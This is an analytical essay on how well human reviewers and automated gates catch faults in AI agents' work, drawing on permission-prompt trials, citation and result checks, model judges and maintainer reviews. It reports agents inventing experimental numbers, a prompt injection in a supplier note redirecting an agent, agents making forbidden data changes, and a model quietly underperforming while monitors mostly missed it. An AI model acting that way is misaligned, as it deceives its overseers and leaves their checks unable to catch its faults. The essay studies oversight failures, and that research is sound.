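Anthropic ran the largest experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

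The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Human review would have caught few of those, since testers stopped only 5% of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone.

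Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but so could differences between testers. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would also have received more of the late swaps. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

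Fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts, and others may not have understood the commands.

The setting may also have made the testers careless. A wrong approval had no consequences for them, and they could reasonably have thought a test environment was disposable. Developers would probably look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But people who know someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual.

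The sample is large enough that the true rate under these conditions is probably between 12% and 16%. This rate applies only to commands that are dangerous on their face, not to faults such as a miscounted table or a weak argument. Anthropic also does not report how often testers rejected harmless prompts, and it sells the product that the result favours.

### Requests that are easier to judge

Experiments by outside researchers found much higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went further, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Every request described the action in plain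 language.

The 34 people who had to approve each action blocked the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 6%. Some of the unrequested actions they allowed may have been welcome. Thirty people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the catch rate is about 68%.

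Yan's results also bear on the argument that people would judge requests more carefully if they saw fewer. A model approved eight of the necessary actions for another 44 participants and left them ten requests, including all seven unrequested actions. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who saw all 18 requests. Another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. However, the whole session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how fewer requests would affect someone who faces hundreds a day.

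In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the problem is visible only in the file's history.

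Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
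| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply showing reviewers the evidence. The last screen added a sentence that put the facts together, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. That screen's advantage over the log could be due to chance. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 requests with either screen. Errors that pass through several stages of a research project also depend on such a chain.

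Evidence also takes time to read. At these speeds, reviewing 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the organised evidence. A team can spend the extra time on a few important requests, but probably not on every command.

The share of faulty requests was far higher in these experiments than in ordinary work. Half of the requests were unsafe in Hossain and colleagues' study, and seven of 18 went too far in Yan's, compared with one per session in Anthropic's. Someone who finds a fault in every second request has a reason to keep looking, so Hossain and colleagues' volunteers would probably catch fewer than 76% of unsafe requests in ordinary work. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend varying the frequency of violations in future studies.

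### Prompts and plans in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An approval rate does not measure how many faults users catch. If 1% of prompts are dangerous and users catch them at the rate seen in the trial, only one or two of every 30 rejections would stop something dangerous.

Often nobody sees an approval prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent run all actions without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

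Users reject plans much more often than single actions. Anthropic reports that they turn down 39% of the plans Claude presents, and cites this as a sign of closer scrutiny. Users do seem to pay attention to plans, since few would reject one without reading any of it. But they may reject a plan to add a requirement, ask for a different library or change their minds, and not because they found a fault. A user might reject two plans as a matter of taste and then approve a third that rests on a false assumption. The share of faults that users catch in plans is therefore unknown, although they do engage with plans at a point when changes are easy to make.

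Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to measuring the harm that gets past review. Serious harm that the user had not requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come from accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a production database.

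These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much riskier than the average one. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or any human check of the model's grades. The manual sessions may also include commands that ran under a standing rule without anyone seeing them. If so, the 6.3% describes manual mode as people actually use it. That makes it a fair comparison for a company choosing a default setting, but it doesn't measure what attentive reviewers miss.

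### Reviewing finished work

At many checkpoints, a person judges a finished result. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 20 people who use AI agents at least weekly. The researchers gave agents a set of office tasks and selected runs in which either the agent or the person writing the prompt had made a mistake. Participants watched replays of these runs and decided whether the agent had completed the task correctly.

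Participants reviewed two or three runs each, in 46 sessions total. In half of the sessions, they had a chat window with the prompt, a list of completed steps and the final output. In the other half, they could also open a workflow view, a diagram of the agent's steps with the inputs and outputs of each. They judged the run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat alone (30%) and 15 of 23 with the workflow view (65%).

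| Task | Mistake | Correct with chat | Correct with workflow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three CVs for a job in Europe | The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles by topic | The prompt swapped the destinations of the two groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Catalogue books in three lists | The prompt left out the non-fiction list | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews to a sheet | The agent added the old reviews too | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

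The workflow view helped most when a mistake changed the structure of the process. In the book task, for example, participants could see that the diagram had two branches where it needed three. The view was less useful for the CVs, because spotting that mistake meant questioning a place name. In the customer review task, the agent had read the old entries but never used them to filter the new ones. The only sign was a missing link between two steps, and most participants overlooked it. The Superfund miscount would probably have been just as hard to see, because every expected step was there and the mistake was inside one of them, which treated rows as sites.

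How participants checked the work also mattered. Those who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in one of ten. One participant wrongly passed the CV task after seeing three CVs and three rows in the sheet and assuming the agent had succeeded. Seto, too, found the Superfund miscount by comparing sources.

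Wu and colleagues did not assign people a checking method, so those who compared sources may have been more careful or more skilled. But Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study that points in the same direction. In it, 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault.

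Every run in Wu and colleagues' study contained a mistake, so the study cannot provide a false alarm rate, and a participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. Each cell had only five or six people, too few for firm conclusions about any single task. Even so, people with an ordinary chat window missed most of the mistakes although nobody had to answer a long series of prompts, so sending reviewers fewer requests would not fix the problem.

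### How experienced developers review

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- **Control in advance:** They write standing instructions and set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
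- **Joint planning:** They draft a plan with the agent and divide the job into small pieces that they can test separately.
- **Monitoring in real time:** They watch the agent work and step in if it goes wrong.
- **Review afterwards:** They read the code, run tests and ask for corrections.

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest the tasks were so small that the agent finished before watching became worthwhile. Intervening did not always help either. One developer found that an agent stayed off track after a correction, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

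Review afterwards was the kind of oversight they discussed most, and they used four shortcuts to get through it.

| Shortcut | What the developer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the plan | Checks the plan and assumes that the agent followed it | Departures from the plan |
| Trust the tests | Treats code that passes its tests as correct | Faults that no test covers |
| Skim | Looks over the changes, the summary and the agent's reasons | Faults that look normal |
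| Defer to the agent | Accepts its choices in an unfamiliar language or field | Faults that only an expert would recognise |

Approving a good plan does not ensure that the agent will carry it out, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a few decisive checkpoints. The Superfund miscount, for example, occurred under a sound plan. Relying on tests works only if the tests are good. One developer argued that people could ignore the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the test cases, but someone would then have to review those cases as carefully as the code.

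The last shortcut can look like a full review. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers were similar. Similar answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because different models often make the same errors.

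Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers take longer to understand code they did not write, and they have to review the program again after each correction because it may have changed other parts. Some developers reviewed much more strictly, especially when other systems depended on the code. One approved each line individually because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

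In a study from the same period, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) found more careful habits. They watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed another 99. Nine of the 13 were changing code in a field they knew, and all nine reviewed every change. Three were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output. The developers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more thorough. Still, both studies suggest that people review an agent's work least closely in the areas they know least, where they also most need its help.

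Neither study counted the faults that got through, and reviewers' own accounts are a poor substitute. In interviews with 12 people about everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that lapses in oversight often happened without the user noticing. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on time, fatigue, their trust in the agent, and how risky the task felt. A reviewer may therefore catch much less at some times than at others without realizing it.

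### From approving to interrupting

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the time between the agent starting work and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

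Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention. Other explanations are possible, and the company acknowledges some of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so new users were partly following the settings. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

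Users interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed one.

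The large share of interruptions for slowness fits what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard. Developers who did not watch closely noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. A fault that doesn't slow the agent, such as Seto's miscount, gives no such sign.

Interrupting comes too late to stop fast, irreversible actions, but these seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly one million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged this from limited context, and some of the actions may have been tests. If the figure is roughly right, a person who approved only irreversible actions would review fewer than one in 100. That would leave time for the more detailed requests that Hossain and colleagues tested.

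### An expert report with invented references

Expert sign-off can miss errors that are easy to check. In December 2024, an Australian government department commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. According to Newsday (2025), Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, then found up to 20 errors in it, including references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a federal court judge.

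According to letters released by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. Deloitte confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, and complained that Deloitte had not told it AI was behind the errors. It learned of the problem only when a journalist contacted it in August.

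Rudge spotted the first error immediately because the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of, and its title seemed outside the colleague's field. Someone who didn't know the colleague's work could have found the error by searching a library catalogue. Either nobody checked the references before publication, or someone did and nobody acted on the results.

Deloitte's chief risk officer later oversaw a full review of the report. The firm corrected the references and the summary of the court case but said its findings and recommendations had not changed. It agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587 of about A$440,000.

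This is a single case that is known because it went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often expert review fails. The report was also not produced by an autonomous agent working in stages. But the errors came from tasks that sound too minor to need a checkpoint, and they ended up in a document meant to give the government independent assurance. A senior reviewer who concentrated on the findings could have approved them in good faith without opening any of the references. A checkpoint for the final claims needs to specify whether the reviewer must also check their sources.

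### A test with planted errors

None of these studies measured what experts catch when they review the plans, results and drafts of their own projects. A research group could measure this by having someone outside the review plant errors in a small, random share of those documents before the reviewer sees them. For example, a plan might use a list of chemicals that does not fit the question, a results table might count rows instead of sites, and a draft might cite a paper that does not exist.

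Reviewers would know that planted errors occur but not where. As soon as a reviewer decided, the group would reveal the error and remove it, so that no later stage used the faulty version. Reviewers would also have to give a reason for each rejection. Otherwise, someone who rejected a faulty plan as a matter of taste would appear to have caught the fault. The group would estimate the false alarm rate from reviewers' decisions on unaltered work.

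Such a test would need about 40 planted errors for each type of review to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 80%. If one artefact in 20 contains a planted error, reviewers would have to check 800 plans, 800 results and 800 drafts for each rate the group wants to compare. Several laboratories or companies would probably have to pool their data. Planting errors more often would be faster, but it would keep reviewers unusually alert, as the high share of unsafe requests probably did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

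Random placement would also help to separate fatigue from differences between reviewers. If the same person catches fewer errors late in the day than early on, the drop cannot be due to other reviewers' haste. The group could also run its automated gates on the same artefacts and make a table like the one from Anthropic's trial, showing how many of the errors that the gates miss are caught by a person.

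Planted errors are limited to mistakes that somebody thought of. To find other mistakes, a second expert would have to redo a random sample of the approved work from the original data, without seeing the first reviewer's comments.

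## What automated quality gates catch and miss

A program could have looked up every reference in Deloitte's welfare report within minutes, applying the same test to each. Automated gates do this kind of work well because someone can specify exactly what to check and the answer is already in a file or database.

### Tracing every number to a measurement

Liu and colleagues built two such gates into AutoResearchClaw. The first is a registry of experimental results, which guards against invented numbers. It holds the average, the standard deviation and the result of each run for every condition. The experiment code must report its results through a module it cannot alter, and the agent that writes the paper can read the registry but not change it.

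The pipeline fills in the paper's tables directly from the registry. After the agent writes the draft, a program extracts every number from the text and looks for it in the registry under the condition the text describes. Suppose a new method scored 0.91 and the baseline 0.87. A draft that gives the baseline's score as 0.91 fails the check, even though 0.91 appears in the registry. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the gate rejects sound drafts. It could reject one that includes a figure calculated from the measurements, such as a percentage improvement.

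The second gate checks references in four databases. It first looks up the DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, in CrossRef. It then searches OpenAlex for similar titles, looks for a matching preprint, and tries Semantic Scholar, in that order. A language model judges whether the reference is relevant and labels it verified, suspicious or hallucinated. The pipeline deletes hallucinated references before it finalises a draft.

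Liu and colleagues tested the fully automated pipeline with and without the registry, keeping the best of three runs on each of ten topics. With the registry, three of the ten papers scored high enough for acceptance, and a manual audit found no invented values. Without it, five scored high enough, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

Removing the gate therefore left two acceptable papers with genuine numbers, compared with three when it was in place. Ten topics are too few to conclude much from that difference, but the three fabricated papers show that agents sometimes invent results when nothing stops them. The fabrication rate may be lower in single runs, because keeping the best of three runs favours papers with invented numbers if those numbers make a paper look stronger.

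All three papers also received passing scores, so the grading did not detect the invented values. An invented accuracy of 0.91 looks like a measured one, and the only way to tell them apart is to compare them with the log.

### What scholar-skill's gates test

Zhang's social science plug-in, scholar-skill, takes a project through 18 phases with 53 gate items. It has hard stops at five points: data safety, the literature and theory, readiness to draft, citations, and ethics.

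| Property tested | Example | A fault that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The results section must mention every table and figure the analysis produced | A table that counts the wrong thing |
| Format | Every table opens as a web page, TeX or Word file, and every figure is a PDF or PNG | A chart with a misleading scale |
| Existence of a source | The plug-in looks for each reference in the researcher's own library, three databases and finally the web | A real source that does not support the claim |
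| Consistency | Every table, figure and statistic in the text traces back to a script, and a fresh run gives the same output | A mistake in the script, which the fresh run repeats |
| Completion | Criticisms that several simulated reviewers share must be settled before the paper moves on | A weak answer marked as settled |
| Data safety | A program searches data files for patterns that look like personal information | A person who can be recognised from a combination of harmless details |

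Zhang also tries to prevent invented references. The plug-in treats the model's memory of the literature as unreliable, so it first builds a pool of references confirmed in the researcher's library. The agent may cite only from this pool, and a later check replaces any other reference with a marker showing that a citation is needed.

Most of these checks take little effort and are worth having, although Zhang does not report how many errors any of them catch. They would not have caught Seto's miscount of the Superfund sites. The table existed, opened, and came from a known script, and rerunning the script would have produced the same wrong groups. Zhang writes that the plug-in's verification should supplement human oversight and never replace it.

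### Eight identical results

One of AutoResearchClaw's papers shows how a draft can pass a good gate and still be useless. The paper was supposed to find out which way of splitting data for cross-validation gives the most accurate estimates when the dataset is small. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, to estimate how well the model will predict new data.

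The fully automated run was meant to compare eight strategies, but the results showed an estimation bias of exactly zero, with zero variance, for all eight. Real strategies on small datasets do not produce such results, so the experiment had probably gone wrong. An automated checker detected that the conditions were identical and raised a warning about the zero variance, but the run continued.

The agent then wrote a complete paper. Its numbers passed the registry gate because the experiment had actually produced the zeros and the pipeline had logged them. But every strategy got the same result, so the comparison could not show which one to use. The final quality check gave the paper 4.0 out of 10, below the acceptance mark of 5, but only after the pipeline had analysed the results and drafted, reviewed and revised the text.

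The registry gate tests whether each number came from a measurement, but not whether the measurements can answer the question, which was what mattered here. Any gate has this limit because it checks a property someone chose in advance and cannot test whether that property is the important one.

Making the warning a hard stop would have saved this run, but a gate that blocked every tie would also reject sound experiments. Two settings of an option that has no effect, for example, should give the same score. Stopping is much safer when eight strategies all show zero bias and zero variance.

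In the mode with six targeted review points, the system received scripted human guidance to check that the strategies produced different results. That run reported real differences among nine strategies and scored 8.0. Because the guidance named the exact fault, the comparison shows that the right question would have saved the paper, but not how often an expert would think to ask it.

Automated gates also missed some faults that any reader would notice. Liu and colleagues audited 20 finished papers and found that the abstract came before the title in all of them. In nine, notes from the pipeline's memory of earlier runs had leaked into the text.

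### References that do not support the claim

Citation gates have a similar weakness. Suppose a draft cites Granovetter's 1973 article on weak ties for the claim that close friends are the best source of new information. Granovetter argued nearly the opposite, but the article exists and is about the right subject, so the citation would pass every database lookup and probably the relevance check.

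A lookup would also have missed the invented quotation from a judge in Deloitte's report if the court case cited for it was real. To catch that, a person or a model has to open the source and compare it with the claim. Scholar-skill's internal review panel includes an agent that considers citation evidence, but Zhang does not report how well it does this.

Checking a paper's references also cannot reveal works it should have cited but didn't. One of the papers Liu and colleagues audited cited only two works.

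### Code that passes its tests

Software tests are probably the most widely used automated gates, and their results can be compared directly with the decisions of the people who would have to maintain the code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes this comparison using SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, agents fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests grade the result.

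In a METR study, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

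Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not solve the original problem.

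Failing the tests was much more informative than passing them. In a small check of 27 problems, maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. A team can therefore send failed code straight back to the agent, but it should not treat a pass as approval.

The size of the gap may have changed since the study, because its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models have improved greatly. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a person whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better prompting and feedback would fix many of the problems. That is a reason to return the maintainer's comments to the agent, though a maintainer still has to write them.

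More recent data suggest that code needs further work even after it is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) tracked 6,774 merged changes by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same popular open-source projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents may have been given different kinds of work, which could explain part of the difference. Of the fixes to agents' changes, 69.6% came from the agent that made the change, which means much of the repair is automated too.

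### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Mathematics has the strictest automated gate. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions. But someone first has to translate the theorem from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, and Lean cannot check that the translation matches the original meaning.

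*Beyond LLM Judge* describes a project to translate a large reference work on mathematical functions. Agents had produced complete proofs for 1,142 statements, but only 641 had passed the project's translation checks. At least 501 of the proved statements therefore had not been confirmed as faithful to the original.

The project uses three kinds of check. In the first, one model compares the Lean statement with the original, and another translates the Lean statement back into English so that a judge can compare the translation with the original. In the second, a program picks numerical values and calculates whether the statement holds for them. The third looks for vacuous theorems, such as those with contradictory assumptions. One way to find them is to replace the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

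That happened with a theorem about the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros by their distance from the origin. The Lean version ordered them by real part, one of the two coordinates of a complex number, and also assumed that the list was complete. No list can satisfy both assumptions, and anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof. Every model judge in the comparison rated the translation as faithful, and only the placeholder test caught the fault. This is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because the project added the test after a review of this proof exposed the problem.

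In another case, the translation was faithful but the original was false. It claimed that for a certain kind of function f there is a constant C such that, for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1,

|1 − Σₖ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

where the sum runs from k = 0 to m. The numerical check found a counterexample, f(z) = eᶻ. With m = 1, the sum is 1 + z, so the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|². This requires C to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches zero, so no constant will do. The model judges passed this statement as well. They had been asked about the translation, and on that question they were right.

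The table compares the combined checks with single model judges on three sets of statements. The catch rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Collection | Method | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own | Combined checks | 98% | 45% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 90% | 18% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 12% |
| Graduate-level problems | Combined checks | 97% | 38% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 91% | 11% |
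| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 3% |
| Undergraduate problems | Combined checks | 93% | 15% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 87% | 8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 1% |

The combined checks missed the fewest errors but raised many more false alarms. The project's own collection is also a lenient test, because it includes errors from the project's history and deliberate variations on them. On the graduate-level problems, the reported false alarm rate is too high, because expert review found 61 real faults among statements labelled correct. All 41 of the numerical check's flags on such statements were justified. But that check works only on statements a computer can evaluate, and it can miss an error that affects only a few isolated points.

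### When a model judges the work

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether model judges notice when an agent changes a customer's data against the rules. The agents handled simulated requests to an airline and a shop from the tau2-bench benchmark. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancelled it even though the airline's policy did not allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it after reading the transcript.

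Across 2,160 conversations, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice. It agreed with the benchmark's answer key, which specifies what the database should contain at the end, only 56.2% of the time. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed by the answer key, which accounts for nearly all the disagreement. A team that tested this judge only by running it twice would have thought it very reliable.

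Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations by hand. They found 11 with a forbidden change and 55 that the agent had handled entirely correctly. Im compared three models as judges, with and without the company's policy document, and a simple rule that uses no model. The rule compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one took place.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
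|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The policy document made little difference to the weaker judges. With it, the strongest judge caught all 11 forbidden changes but also rejected 40 of the 55 correct conversations, which would make it useless as a hard stop. Because there were only 11 forbidden changes, its true miss rate without the policy could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

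The simple rule's perfect score follows from the definition, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the answer key expected no change, which is what the rule checks. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the two annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The rule caught 24 of these, and the strongest judge, without the policy, caught 34. In most of the conversations the rule missed, a change was due but the agent got its content or timing wrong. The two might work well together, but Im did not test a combination.

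The rule also requires someone to specify which requests should lead to a change. This is much less work than writing a full answer key, but it is impossible when nobody knows a task's correct outcome in advance.

### A gate that cannot see the evidence

Im also tested model gates that checked each change before the agent made it. Without gates, 11.1% of conversations included a forbidden change, and adding gates did not significantly reduce that rate. In the shop tasks with GPT-4.1, the strictest arrangement turned 17 successes into failures and four failures into successes. That difference could be due to chance, since Im made eight such comparisons.

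The records of two failed conversations suggest that the digest shown to the gate left out information it needed. In one, a customer made a legitimate request to modify a pending order. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The digest kept only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status came at character 950. After the last rejection, the hard stop ended the conversation with the order unchanged. In the other, the digest had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity.

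In the shop tasks, 59% of the database results were longer than the 800-character limit, so the limit could have caused the same fault in many other conversations, but Im did not measure how many. A team can find such faults by giving a new gate work that the team knows is sound and reading the reasons for each rejection. Human reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment also did better when they saw more of the evidence.

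### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

Kohli's nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The same lack of independence appears in the two mathematical cases, where models from OpenAI and Anthropic passed both statements, as did two specialised scoring systems. A tenth or twentieth judge of the same kind would probably have passed them too.

Shared blind spots are even more likely when the same model writes and reviews, as in HLER, and models also tend to prefer their own work. Telling a model to act as a methodologist can direct its attention to the design, but does not give it knowledge it lacks.

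Criticism from the same model can still be useful. AutoResearchClaw has three agents, all using the same underlying model, debate each set of hypotheses and results in roles such as a sceptic that questions the statistics. When Liu and colleagues removed the debates, the average score of the best papers fell from 5.62 to 4.25, and the number accepted fell from three to one. A model often overlooks faults in its own work that it would recognise if asked to look for them. Debates can catch those faults, but not ones the model fails to recognise even when asked.

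For those faults, a different kind of check is more promising than another reader. The numerical check disproved the false bound by calculating values, so its result did not depend on how persuasive the argument for the bound was.

### Work that an agent leaves undone

*Beyond LLM Judge* recommends human gates at every stage partly because unsupervised agents may spend a long time stuck on one problem or secretly skip work. In the translation project, every equation must therefore either pass its gate or appear in a document with the reason it did not. An expert then decides the difficult cases, such as which of several conventions a definition should follow.

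This procedure reveals missing work, but poorly done work can still look finished. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. A gate with a fixed pass mark is poorly suited to catching this, because work can pass and still be far below what the model could have produced.

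## Whether agents' weakness in judgement will last

The case for leaving framing and interpretation to humans depends largely on agents doing them badly. Zhang and others expect that weakness to last, because these tasks depend on knowledge people can't fully put into words. Their opponents expect each generation of models to take over more of this work, as has already happened with coding. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. They were right about engineering, which agents now do well, but it is still unclear whether agents will become good at generating ideas and exercising judgement.

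Teams can keep a human checkpoint built around agents' weak judgement if that weakness is permanent, but they need to retest the checkpoint whenever they change models if the weakness is temporary.

### Six models on one employer's tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on work its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing charts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports hand-graded results for six recent models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

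On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a model is poorly suited to choosing between its own plan and an expert's. The best results came from two Claude models, which matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A score of 82% does not mean a model is 82% of the way to doing the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an October report on the same kind of test, points out that models may meet the easy criteria and miss the hard ones. For example, models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

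The two reports also give some support to the view that agents' judgement is improving, though not with every new generation. In October, the leading models were Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with an average of 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's models gained 17 points in one release and OpenAI's gained nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has a similar impression from users' reactions, which is that the newer OpenAI model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, a fault Mowshowitz thought earlier models had left behind.

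Epoch's test is also biased toward showing failure. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops every task that models master, the remaining tasks will always be ones they haven't mastered. The number of tasks Epoch has dropped is therefore better evidence about the trend than failures on the remaining tasks.

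### Rediscovering a training method

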